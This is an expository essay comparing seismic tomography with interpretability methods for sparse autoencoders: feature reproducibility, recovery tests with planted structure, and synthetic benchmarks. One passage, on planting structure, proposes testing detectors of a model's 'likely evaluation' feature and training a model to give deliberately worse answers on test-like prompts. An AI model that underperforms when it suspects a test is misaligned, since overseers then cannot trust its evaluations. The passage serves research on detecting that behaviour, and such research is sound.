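$$\frac{L\kappa^2}{2}\,\varepsilon + \frac{\tau}{\varepsilon} + \nu ,$$

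where $\varepsilon$ is now the size of the push and no longer the damping factor. As in the earlier bound for a single mask, $L$ is the largest curvature of the output score (there called $K$), $\tau$ the inaccuracy left in the measured change, and $\nu$ the sampling error. The new symbol, $\kappa^2$, is the largest average squared length of the combined push for any mask in the set, before multiplication by $\varepsilon$.

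The first term grows with the push and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, $L\kappa^2/2 - \tau/\varepsilon^2$, to zero gives the best size:

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}} .$$

For example, if $L = 0.5$, $\kappa = 1$ and $\tau = 0.01$, the best push size is 0.2, and the first two terms add up to 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. They add up to 0.26 at size 1 and 0.21 at size 0.05.

Erramilli didn't estimate $L$ or $\tau$ in the experiments, so the formula is an untested guide to what a researcher should measure. It applies only to estimating how fast the score changes as a component begins to move. If the claim is about removing a head completely, the researcher has to test a change of that size. A small correction to the gradient estimates may then be enough. At the larger of the two push sizes in Erramilli's small transformer, multiplying all the gradient estimates by a single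 fitted factor raised the average $R^2$ on new masks from 0.818 to 0.960. Fitting that factor on only eight pushes gave 0.948.

Erramilli's stopping rule for such corrections is close to the one used in tomography. The researcher adds detail to the model, such as interactions between heads, only while the error on held-out masks exceeds the estimated noise and the added detail reproducibly reduces that error.

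### The kind of preference

The misfit target sets the strength of a preference but doesn't show which preference to use. Three common ones give different answers for the heads, all of which fit the two measurements exactly:

| Preference | Answer |
|---|---|
| Smallest sum of squares | (2, 1, −1) |
| Smallest sum of absolute values, which favours sparse answers | (3, 0, 0) |
| Smallest differences between neighbouring entries, which favours smooth answers | (2.25, 0.75, −0.75) |

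The sparse method returns (3, 0, 0) whether the true effects are (3, 0, 0) or (2, 1, −1), so this result is not evidence that only one head matters.

Rerunning an analysis with a different preference is an easy way to see what the first preference contributed. Here, the size of head 2's effect depends on the method, while the difference between heads 1 and 3 is always 3. But the check can miss answers that fit equally well, such as (0, 3, −3), which the null-space shuttle found. In that answer head 1 has no effect, whereas all three preferences give head 1 the largest effect because none of them favours such large entries.

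Loris and colleagues compared regularisation preferences on artificial travel-time data, with 24,000 measurements, 10 per cent noise and 262,144 cells. In one test the true structure was a checkerboard that needed only 99 nonzero coefficients when described with Haar wavelets, which are blocky patterns of various sizes. A sparsity penalty on the wavelet coefficients recovered the checkerboard almost perfectly. The result got worse when they shifted the checkerboard relative to the wavelets or changed the size of its squares, because its description was then no longer sparse.

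They also tried a realistic body of underground salt. The same penalty and wavelets produced a blocky image with nearly as large an overall error as simple damping. The best method on that measure favoured regions of constant value, but it blurred the edges of the salt more than the blocky method did. Loris and colleagues conclude that the right preference depends on whether the scientist needs accurate strengths or accurate edges. (They used the same simplified wave physics to make the data and to invert them, so the tests compare penalties but don't show how well any of them would do on real data.)

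SAEs depend on a sparsity preference in the same way. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls sparsity the selection principle that picks one of the many lists of coefficients that fit an activation. The shifted checkerboard suggests that sparsity will pick a bad list if the dictionary is wrong, and in the paper's controlled experiments SAEs did learn dictionaries with substantially wrong directions.

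### How many SAE features should be active

An SAE has no obvious counterpart to measurement noise. Researchers can read activations exactly, apart from rounding, so the rule $\chi \approx N$ would require almost perfect reconstruction. Nobody can calculate how much an SAE should leave out without already knowing the features. A researcher could choose a practical tolerance by replacing the activation with its reconstruction and accepting the reconstruction if the network's predictions get only slightly worse. This tests whether the reconstruction is good enough for a purpose, but the features could still be wrong.

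A better reconstruction can come from worse features. Suppose a network represents "snow" and "cold" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. In 100 texts only snow is active, in 100 only cold, and in 100 both. An SAE has the correct dictionary, with one entry for each feature, but can use only one entry per activation. It reconstructs the first 200 activations perfectly and misses one of the two features in the rest, for a total squared error of 100. Tilting the snow entry halfway towards cold lets it reconstruct the combined activations perfectly, but leaves a squared error of 1/2 on each snow-only activation. The total error falls to 50, even though the snow entry is now wrong.

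Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found this effect in trained SAEs. Researchers set the average number of active entries, known as L0, either directly or through a penalty. In a toy system with 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, an SAE with an L0 of 11 learned all the features correctly. With an L0 of 5, every entry mixed several features, yet the SAE's mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary under the same limit. Researchers commonly choose the SAE with the best reconstruction at a given sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary.

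The mixing follows the correlations between features. Each entry picks up some of the features that tend to occur with its own and a negative amount of those that tend to exclude it, so an entry for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the Harry Potter feature. Setting L0 too high also causes mixing, but many entries were still correct at an L0 of 18. An SAE that started training at an L0 of 20 and came down to 11 learned the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up to 11 never fully recovered. Starting too high therefore seems safer when the right L0 is unknown.

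To find the correct L0 without knowing the features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the overlap between dictionary entries as the average absolute cosine between pairs. In the toy system, overlap was lowest at the correct L0. In SAEs for the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and the SAEs also did best on more than 100 probing tasks at about that L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

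Their measure is better at ruling out bad values of L0 than at finding the best one. For one layer of Gemma, the overlap was nearly flat over a wide range, and they suspect that a single L0 can be too high for some entries and too low for others. The toy features were perpendicular, so any overlap came from mixing. If the features of a real network overlap even without mixing, the measure is harder to interpret.

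### Why error bars leave out the modelling choices

Seismologists compute a resolution matrix for a particular grid, damping factor and theory of wave propagation, so it can't show how the image would change if any of these were different. Fichtner and colleagues therefore argue that formal measures understate the uncertainty. They list "all the little choices", which include how to correct for the crust, which rock properties to leave out, and whether to minimise squared or absolute differences. Each may have a small effect, but together they may dominate the uncertainty, and nobody can calculate exactly how much they add.

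The five mantle models in their quiz illustrate this:

| Model | Main data | Method | One of its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| S40RTS | About 26 million surface-wave measurements, 400,000 shear-wave travel times, whole-Earth oscillations | Rays, plus a fit to the oscillations | Vertical detail gets coarser with depth |
| SEMUCB-WM1 | Body and surface waves from 273 earthquakes | Simulated seismograms | The starting model has a smoothed crust |
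| SPiRaL | About 4 million P-wave and 50,000 shear-wave travel times, surface-wave maps | Rays | Density keeps its starting values |
| GLAD-M35 | Body and surface waves from 2,160 earthquakes | Simulated seismograms | The crust has a sharp lower boundary |
| REVEAL | Complete seismograms from 2,366 earthquakes | Simulated seismograms | Only shear waves may have speeds that depend on direction |

All five models show the pattern of continents, oceans and plate boundaries in the top 400 km, weak variations between 1,000 and 2,000 km, and two large slow provinces at the base of the mantle. They differ in the strength and sharpness of their anomalies, and some contain intricate structures that others lack. The slow provinces are weakest in S40RTS, possibly because its vertical detail is coarse at depth. In some slices the pattern changes abruptly at 660 km depth, and Fichtner and colleagues suspect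 this comes from the starting model or from describing the upper and lower mantle separately.

Fichtner and colleagues propose treating the differences between research groups' models as information. In ordinary Monte Carlo sampling, a computer uses the same data and method throughout to generate many random models that fit the data, and the spread of those models shows the uncertainty. Research groups that make different choices are also sampling the models that fit, which the paper calls "Community Monte Carlo". This works only if the models are diverse enough, so Fichtner and colleagues urge seismologists to make deliberately different models instead of aiming for agreement. Climate scientists already do something similar when they compare projections from many groups.

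The spread between five models doesn't give a probability, because five groups' choices aren't a random sample of all reasonable choices. The groups also used different data, which accounts for some of the spread. But if every model fits the data acceptably, the true uncertainty is at least as large as the spread.

### How far SAE features recur

Interpretability researchers can generate such a spread much more easily, by training many SAEs on the same network. Several recent studies have done this and counted how many features recur across the SAEs.

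In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting weights. They matched the entries of two SAEs one to one and counted a feature as shared if the matched entries' directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the dictionary. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and called a feature stable if at least 95 per cent of the other runs contained a similar dictionary direction. They also compared several SAE architectures.

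*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, October 2026) varied the amount of data instead. It compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature.

| Comparison | SAE | Features that recur |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose: seeds, Pythia-160M | TopK, 32,768 entries | 42% |
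| Paulo and Belrose: seeds, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 entries | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues: seeds, GPT-2 | TopK, 64 active | 52% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues: seeds, GPT-2 | JumpReLU, 58 active | 62% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues: seeds, GPT-2 | ReLU, 62 active | 81% |
| Ghosh and colleagues: 5 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK / ReLU | 2% / 28% |
| Ghosh and colleagues: 50 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK / ReLU | 29% / 47% |

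BatchTopK keeps the largest coefficients across a batch of activations instead of within each one. The studies use different models and definitions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Within each study, the researcher's choices make a large difference. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap between runs when they made the dictionary larger or allowed more active entries, and more when they trained for longer. But when Gerasimov and colleagues trained on up to 10 billion tokens, about 8 per cent of features still appeared in almost none of the other runs.

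Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, even though only 2 per cent of the BatchTopK features matched. Some of the looser pairings were meaningless, such as a feature for medical words paired with one for mathematical expressions and code. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same features as the data grow, but the proof assumes that the best SAE has a unique set of features. A researcher would want to know whether real activations satisfy that assumption.

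Two features can have similar directions and still be active on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared features by their effect on a vision model's output. Li removed a feature from the model's activations, separately removed its closest match among the features of an SAE with another seed, and compared the resulting changes. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Across three combinations of model, layer and dictionary size, 12 to 70 per cent of pairs passed, and none did when Li shuffled the pairs. Each SAE had only 4,000 training images, so more data might raise these figures. Comparing directions in the encoder and the dictionary predicted the outcome for at least 96 per cent of pairs, so the checks in the other studies, which take less compute, are usually a reasonable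 substitute.

### Why agreement between SAEs is not proof

Training runs can agree because they share a choice, such as the random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study had used these SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers, and Paulo and Belrose think its success probably depended on the shared seed. The data-size comparison may have a similar problem. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show, the matching features have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from unrelated random weights.

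Training with different seeds doesn't remove errors that come from the training objective. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary wherever it starts, so runs with many different seeds could learn the same mixed features. An entry that the sparsity penalty favours, like the "labrador" entry in Dorrell's analysis, could also appear in every run without being a unit of the network's computation.

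Selecting for agreement could even make an SAE worse. When Gerasimov and colleagues reduced the number of active entries from 80 to 32, the share of stable features rose from 50 to 62 per cent, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results suggest that SAEs with so few active entries tend to mix features. The two studies used different language models, so nobody has yet shown this conflict in a single model. The same concern applies to Gerasimov and colleagues' proposal to build a new SAE from the features that recur most often. This produces a more stable dictionary with nearly the same reconstruction quality, but it would also keep any error common to all the runs.

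A feature that other runs lack is not necessarily false. Gerasimov and colleagues found that although unstable features rarely recur individually, together they span much the same set of directions in every run. This would happen if, for example, the network used a plane and each SAE learned different axes within it. A claim about the plane might then hold even if a claim about one axis didn't. They also found that removing the unstable features harmed reconstruction and the network's predictions far less than removing a quarter as many stable ones.

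A Community Monte Carlo for SAEs would therefore vary the architecture, dictionary size, L0 and training text as well as the seed. This extends the seismologists' proposal and is not an established practice in interpretability. The researcher would keep the SAEs that preserve the network's predictions to within a stated tolerance and check the claim in each. If the claim is that a feature makes the model refuse a request, the researcher would remove the closest match in each SAE and count the SAEs in which refusals fall.

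The researcher can also look for the structure without an SAE, just as seismologists can see the two slow provinces in the raw delays. One way is to compare the average activation on prompts the model refuses with the average on similar prompts it answers. If the difference has no component along the feature's direction, the feature is doubtful even if every SAE contains it.

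## Designing a recovery test with planted structure

A researcher can test a method by inventing a structure, calculating the data it would produce, and checking whether the method recovers it. The result can then be compared with a known answer. With real data nobody knows the true structure, and agreement between SAEs or between mantle models can't replace that comparison. Seismologists use these recovery tests more than any other check on their images, partly because the tests work even when the resolution matrix $R$ is too large to calculate.

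### The checkerboard test

The usual test pattern is a checkerboard of alternating fast and slow blocks. Rawlinson and Spakman (2016), in *On the use of sensitivity tests in seismic tomography*, explain how the test relates to $R$. It has five steps:

1. Build a test model $m_{\text{test}}$, with blocks about as strong as the anomalies in the real image.
2. Calculate the travel times it would produce for the real earthquakes and stations, along the real study's rays.
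3. Add random errors $e$ of the size expected in the real data, so that $d_{\text{test}} = L\,m_{\text{test}} + e$.
4. Invert these artificial data with the same grid, damping and smoothing as the real data.
5. Compare the result with $m_{\text{test}}$.

If the inversion is linear, the result is

$$\hat m_{\text{test}} = R\,m_{\text{test}} + L^{\dagger} e ,$$

where $L^{\dagger}$ stands for the whole procedure that turns data into an image. The second term is what the errors add, so running the test without errors isolates the first.

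For step 2, Rawlinson and Spakman recommend using the rays from the final model of the real data. If seismologists instead trace new rays through the checkerboard, the first waves to arrive are those that bend towards the fast blocks, so the test measures the resolution of a different set of rays. When Rawlinson and Spakman traced new rays, the blocks smeared much more along the diagonals.

A common mistake in step 3, according to *Adding Noise to Synthetic Data*, is to give artificial data error bars but no actual errors. A method set to reach a misfit the size of the error bars will then leave part of the real signal unfitted, because there is no noise to account for the misfit.

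### Why small blocks can be easier to recover than large ones

Data that resolve small blocks can fail to resolve large ones. Lévêque, Rivera and Wittlinger (1993) constructed an example in which an inversion recovered a detailed checkerboard perfectly but, with the same rays, lost almost all of a coarse one, which lay in the null space.

A simpler example with four cells in a row shows how this can happen. Suppose that one wave goes down through cell 1 and comes up through cell 3, passing beneath cell 2. Another goes down through cell 2 and comes up through cell 4. If each wave travels a distance of 1 in each cell and the deeper rock matches the reference model, the two measurements are $x_1 + x_3$ and $x_2 + x_4$. An undamped inversion splits each sum equally between its two cells:

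| Test structure | Measurements | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2, −2 | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| Coarse pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0, 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| One spike (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0 | (½, 0, ½, 0) |

The test recovers the fine pattern perfectly because cells 1 and 3 happen to have equal values, as do cells 2 and 4. In the coarse pattern, the two values in each pair are opposite and cancel. A researcher who tried only the fine pattern would conclude that the data resolve every cell, when they don't resolve any.

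Rawlinson and Spakman argue that recovery tests can reveal poor resolution but can't prove good resolution. In their words, "Good recovery of one particular test model is relatively meaningless."

### Spikes and other test patterns

The spike in the last row of the table shows that the inversion confuses cells 1 and 3. Rawlinson and Spakman recommend placing a few spikes far apart in the same test model, so that their point-spread functions interfere little with each other.

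They compared spikes with a checkerboard on a map with 3,844 unknowns. Rays crossed from many directions in the northwest, but most ran the same way in the southeast. The checkerboard looked well recovered in the northwest and lost elsewhere, with smearing from northwest to southeast. Some spikes in the northwest were also smeared, which the checkerboard had hidden because neighbouring blocks of opposite sign cancelled each other's smears. Most spikes in the southeast were recovered in some form, though some were stretched to five or six times their width. The spike test took about 8 seconds, whereas calculating $R$ took 12 minutes.

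On this map, blocks and spikes about four times as large were recovered much more accurately, but the 1993 counterexample shows that larger structures aren't always recovered better. Rawlinson and Spakman therefore recommend testing every size of structure the researcher intends to interpret.

They also warn against using the published image, or something very like it, as the test pattern. The waves that seismologists use to image the lower mantle travel steeply through the upper mantle, and Fichtner and colleagues note that the resulting vertical smearing is easily mistaken for a plume. If a seismologist plants that false plume in a test, the same rays will produce it again. The same problem arises in the example with three attention heads, where true effects of (3, 0, 0) gave the estimate (2, 1, −1). A test that plants (2, 1, −1) produces the same two measurements, so the method returns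 (2, 1, −1) exactly and appears to pass.

A more useful test is to remove a feature from the image and see whether the method restores it. Setting head 3's effect to zero gives the test structure (2, 1, 0), for which the method returns (5/3, 4/3, −1/3). This restores a third of head 3's reported effect, although the test structure had none there, so at least that much can come from the other two heads. Seismologists do the same with sunken plates, for example by shortening a plate in the test model to see whether the inversion lengthens it again. In a related "squeezing test", they first explain as much of the real data as possible without the feature, then invert what is left to see whether the data require it.

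### A recent example from Kilauea

In *High-resolution eikonal imaging and uncertainty quantification of the Kilauea caldera* (2025), Gao, Wilding and colleagues followed much of this advice when they imaged the magma system beneath the Hawaiian volcano. They kept the real positions of 45,310 earthquakes and 18 stations, and estimated the noise from the travel-time errors left after locating the earthquakes. They tried checkerboards with blocks of 2, 4 and 8 km. The data resolved blocks of about 4 km in the upper half of the region, and of at least 8 km wherever there were enough rays. Gao and colleagues didn't trust the results for 2 km blocks, or even their error bars.

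They also planted slow bodies where magma might be. The inversion recovered small, shallow chambers well. It also recovered a medium-sized body in the rift zone, but smeared it, and a large deep body, with some errors in shape, position and strength. When they halved the size of the deep body, more false structure appeared around it. At a quarter of the size, the recovered body was no stronger than the false structure that noise produced.

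In the real data, they found a column with a volume of about 117 km³, which they interpret as magma. The tests with planted bodies are stronger evidence that something large exists at depth than they are for its exact volume.

However, the artificial data were more complete than the real data. In the tests, every station recorded every earthquake, which gave 815,580 arrival times each for P and S waves. The real study had 378,074 P-wave times (46 per cent as many) and 280,152 S-wave times (34 per cent). The tests therefore probably overstate the real study's resolution somewhat.

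### The inverse crime

A test also becomes too easy if the researcher uses the same simplified model to make the data and to invert them. This is called an "inverse crime". Wirgin, in *The inverse crime*, traces the name to the mathematicians David Colton and Rainer Kress, who warned that using the same model for both leads to "trivial inversion".

*Noise, Model Mismatch, and the Inverse Crime*, a set of course notes, writes the missing difficulty as a separate error:

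$$e_{\text{model}} = L_{\text{real}}\,m_{\text{real}} - L\,m ,$$

where $L_{\text{real}}$ describes the real measurement process, $m_{\text{real}}$ is the detailed structure, and $L$ and $m$ are the simplified versions that the method uses. Generating the data with $L$ and $m$ makes this error exactly zero, whereas real data always contain some of it.

Wirgin gives an example in which the data depend on the square of the unknown but the method assumes a straight line. Suppose, for illustration, that the true relation is $d = x + 0.5x^2$ and the method assumes $d = x$. If $x$ is 0.4, both the measurement and the method's estimate are 0.48, which is 20 per cent too high. More measurements of the same quantity won't correct this. But if the researcher makes the test data with $d = x$, the method returns exactly 0.4, so the test doesn't reveal the error.

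Less obvious choices can also make a method look better than it is. Rawlinson and Spakman planted two sets of spikes of the same size, one with smooth edges that the inversion's grid could represent and one with sharper edges that it couldn't. The inversion recovered the second set noticeably less well. Loris and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shifted a checkerboard relative to their wavelets. It is much easier to produce a good-looking test than a good model, because the researcher controls the test pattern and the kind of noise, while the Earth may contain shapes the grid can't represent and real data may contain errors nobody thought to simulate.

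Wirgin nevertheless defends committing the inverse crime on purpose, because it can expose ambiguity. Moving a flat mirror by half a wavelength doesn't change the reflection of a wave that hits it head-on. One measurement therefore fits infinitely many mirror positions, even with a perfect model of the reflection. A second measurement at another frequency helps to find the right one. It makes sense to start with data that satisfy all the method's assumptions and then break those assumptions one by one. If the method fails the first test, the cause can't be an error in its forward model. If it passes, the harder tests are still needed to show whether it works on realistic data.

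### Planting structure for an interpretability method

The seismologists' rules also apply to readouts, although the procedure below is derived from their practice and is not standard in interpretability. Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on 50 million tokens and reports a dictionary entry that is active when the model represents its input as a likely evaluation. A recovery test should show whether this SAE would find such a feature if the model had one, and what else might produce a similar entry.

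First, the researcher should keep the real prompts and sample size by adding the planted features to activations from the same 50 million tokens. The researcher then trains a new SAE with the same dictionary size and sparsity setting, and labels its features with the same pipeline. One run can include perhaps 20 planted features to save computation, provided their directions are nearly perpendicular and they appear in different texts, which is equivalent to placing spikes far apart. If two planted features overlap, errors in recovering one may hide errors in recovering the other.

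The planted features also need to vary in strength and frequency. A feature as rare as Neuronpedia's "seismic activity" entry would be active only about 2,500 times in 50 million tokens. A planted feature active on 1 per cent of tokens would appear 200 times as often, so finding it is weak evidence that the method can find rare ones. Strengths should range from well below that of the reported feature to well above it. A very strong planted feature can change which other SAE entries are active, much as a strong checkerboard bends the seismic rays.

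A good score is weaker evidence when fewer features are planted. If the method finds all 20 planted features of a certain strength and frequency, its true success rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, because a method with that rate would find all 20 about 5 per cent of the time.

Some planted features should break the SAE's assumptions. The researcher can make two features occur together most of the time, to see whether the SAE merges them. For a nonlinear feature, the direction can change with its strength $s$, for example by adding

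$$s\,u + 0.5\,s^2\,v$$

to the activation, where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. At a strength of 0.2, the added vector is only 6 degrees from $u$, but at a strength of 2 it is 45 degrees away. An SAE gives each entry a fixed direction, so it may split this one feature into a "weak" entry and a "strong" one.

The analyst shouldn't know which features have been planted. A colleague can plant them, keep the list, and hand over several sets of activations, including some with nothing planted. If a language model writes the labels, it shouldn't be given the list either. Otherwise, an analyst who expects to find a feature for suspicion may accept a vague match, as readers of mantle images do when they expect to see a plume.

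The researcher also has to set the pass mark before anyone opens the list. It could require the SAE to find at least 16 of the 20 features planted at the strength and frequency of the reported one, with no more than two false finds. An entry could count as a find if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with the planted direction and it is active on most of the planted tokens. Gao and colleagues used artificial data both to choose how much to smooth and to measure resolution. An interpretability researcher who uses planted features both to choose settings and to measure recovery should use different features for each, because the chosen settings may work better on the test features than on the real data. The course notes on the inverse crime similarly warn that neural networks can learn the quirks of a simulation and then do well only on data from that simulation. A verbaliser trained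 on planted secrets should therefore be tested on secrets that someone else planted in a different way.

### Scoring misses, false finds and misplaced finds

A single score can hide the kind of error that matters. Gao and colleagues used a resolvability index that compares the recovered anomalies $r_i$ with the true ones $t_i$ in a small region:

$$\frac{\sum_i (r_i + t_i)^2}{2\sum_i (r_i^2 + t_i^2)} .$$

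The index is 1 for perfect recovery, 0.5 for no recovery and 0 if every anomaly has the wrong sign. A correct pattern at half its true strength still scores 0.9. If the true structure is a single spike and the method puts it at full strength in the neighbouring cell, the index is 0.5, the same as for no recovery.

For a readout, the researcher should therefore count missed features, wrong labels and false finds separately. Suppose a colleague plants 20 features and the analyst reports 18, of which 12 are right, 4 respond to a planted feature but give it the wrong label, and 2 correspond to nothing planted. The method has missed the other 4 planted features. Saying that it "detected 16 of 20" would be true but would hide the wrong labels.

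Which error matters most depends on how the result will be used. Frequent misses undermine a claim that the model has no feature for suspicion, and frequent false finds undermine a claim that it has one. Misplaced finds are the main danger for someone who wants to edit or remove the feature, because the edit may change something else.

### Where to plant the structure

An interpretability researcher can plant structure in four kinds of place. The more realistic ones generally offer less certainty about the truth:

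| Place | Certainty about the truth | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic activations | Complete: every direction, strength and combination | Low: no network computes or uses them |
| Compiled transformers | High: the program and the location of its variables | Low to moderate: a real computation, but a small and unusually tidy one |
| Directions injected into a real model | High for the added vector, low for what the model does with it | Moderate to high: real activations surround an artificial signal |
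| Behaviour trained into a real model | High for the behaviour if its outputs confirm it, low for the mechanism | High, although the training may be unusually narrow |

Synthetic activations take so little compute to generate that thousands of tests are practical. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, for example, studied L0 in a toy system of this kind. The inverse crime is also easiest to commit with synthetic activations, because the obvious way to generate them is to add up fixed directions, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They can't be used to test a claim about what a feature does, because there are no later layers for it to affect.

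A compiled transformer, such as those Erramilli made with Tracr, uses its variables, so a researcher can test whether patching finds the right steps. Rotating the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match makes the test harder, because it spreads each variable over many coordinates without changing the computation.

Injecting a direction puts the planted signal among the model's own features. Rawlinson and Spakman describe a similar option for nonlinear inversions, adding a weak test pattern to the real image instead of to a uniform Earth. The researcher knows which vector was added, but it may have no effect on the model's later computation or may represent something other than the intended concept. A successful test therefore shows that the readout can detect the vector, but a separate experiment is needed to establish what the vector represents in the model.

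Training a behaviour into the model avoids this problem, because the model then produces the behaviour itself. For example, the researcher could train it to give worse answers to prompts that look like tests, and confirm this from its outputs. The researcher can then score whether an analyst discovers the behaviour, but not whether the analyst is right about which head or direction causes it, because training could have produced the behaviour in several ways.

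False finds are hard to count in the last two cases because a real model contains many features that nobody planted, so an unexpected entry could be a mistake or one of those features. The researcher can run the method on the model before and after planting and look for entries that appear only afterwards. But SAEs differ between training runs, so the comparison needs several seeds with and without the planted structure to show how many new entries appear by chance.

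## What recovery tests have found about interpretability methods

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 features in synthetic activations and tried to recover them with four kinds of SAE. Each feature was a random direction in a space of only 100 dimensions, and each activation was the sum of about 20 features of varying strength. Every SAE's settings matched the data, with 3,200 dictionary entries and an average of 20 active at a time. Korznikov and colleagues then compared each planted feature with the closest entry in the learned dictionary.

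### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

In one experiment, all the features were equally common. Three kinds of SAE (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 had a cosine above 0.8 with any dictionary entry. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9 per cent. (A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries, so its first few entries have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. This encourages it to put general concepts first.)

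The experiment commits the inverse crime, so a wrong forward model can't explain the three failures. Neither can a lack of information, since TopK found nearly all the features in the same kind of data. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because it allows exactly 20 active entries on every activation. The other designs limit this number less strictly, so training can more easily arrive at a different dictionary.

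TopK's success is weaker evidence, and TopK did less well when the features differed in frequency, as they do in language. In that test, the most common feature was active on 6 per cent of activations and the rarest on about 3 in a million. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

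A short calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much with so few correct features. In this experiment, the logarithms of the frequencies are evenly spread over 4.3 powers of ten, so the most common fraction $q$ of the features accounts for a share of about

$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all feature activity. For $q = 0.08$ this is 55 per cent, and for $q = 0.43$ it is nearly 99 per cent. TopK therefore found most of what was active at any moment, even though it missed more than half of the features. That might be good enough for a general description of the activations. It's a poor basis for claiming that a model has no feature for some rare thing, such as suspecting a test, because a missing rare feature hardly affects the reconstruction.

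### Features with relatives

Real features also depend on each other, as "labrador" and "dog" do. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that includes such dependencies. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. It groups 10,880 of the features into 128 trees. A child feature can be active only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be active at a time. The test also includes weak correlations between features.

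The SAEs have only 4,096 entries, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect a language model to have more features than any SAE trained on it. No SAE could therefore recover everything. They scored each SAE in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each dictionary entry with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total cosine, and reports the average cosine.
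- F1 measures whether an entry is active when its matching feature is. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the entry's activity that is correct) and recall (the share of the feature's activity that the entry catches).

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 scores, with an F1 of up to about 0.88, but poor reconstruction. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select entries one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1.

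Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found out why by changing the number of dimensions. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more, and most SAEs explained less of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, even as its MCC and F1 fell. It used accidental overlaps between directions to improve its reconstruction, much as an underdamped inversion fits noise.

Linear probes trained with the correct labels reached an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, which have no labels, but it shows that the activations contain these features in a readable form, so a lack of readable information doesn't explain the SAEs' weaker results.

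The evidence that SAEs generally fall short is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of SAE designs. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their own SAEs on SynthSAEBench, TopK came first and Matryoshka last. With 20 active entries, the average cosine between each true feature and its closest entry was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. With 100, it was 0.83 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's main comparison doesn't include TopK, but both studies tested Matryoshka and BatchTopK and ranked them differently. The studies used different training settings and slightly different scores. Until someone finds out which difference matters, neither ranking alone is a good basis for choosing an SAE design.

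### Whether the synthetic data are too unrealistic

Someone who relies on SAEs could reply that these failures come from the artificial data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features for a real model, or how strongly those features correlate. Some features may not be fixed directions, and there may be "unknown unknowns" that no simulation includes.

They answer that the benchmark is a best case. If an SAE fails when every feature is a fixed direction, there is little reason to expect it to succeed when some features aren't. They also point out that the benchmark reproduces several earlier findings about SAEs for language models, including that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct poorly but learn good features, and that supervised probes have an advantage.

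This answer is strong but incomplete, because synthetic data can also be harder than real data in some respects, most clearly in how crowded its features are. In SynthSAEBench, the average feature has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a model the size of Gemma-2-2B would need about a billion features to be that crowded. For 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the same cosine is typically about 0.36, so Korznikov and colleagues' test is probably much more crowded than a real model.

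The condition from compressed sensing supports the same conclusion. It requires the number of dimensions to exceed a constant multiple of $s \log(m/s)$, where $s$ of the $m$ features are active. This quantity is about 101 in the smaller test, which has 100 dimensions, and about 210 in SynthSAEBench, which has 768. The smaller test is close to the point where no method can recover the features, although TopK's 99.9 per cent shows that it hasn't reached it. Real networks may also arrange features that occur together so that they interfere less, whereas both tests choose directions more or less at random.

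The 7 to 9 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how many features an SAE would find in a language model. Both tests confirm that an SAE can reconstruct its input well and still learn the wrong features, and this doesn't depend on how crowded the features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations, the depth of the trees, and the frequency and strength of the features. Across these changes, Matching Pursuit always reconstructed best, but Matryoshka learned the better features overall.

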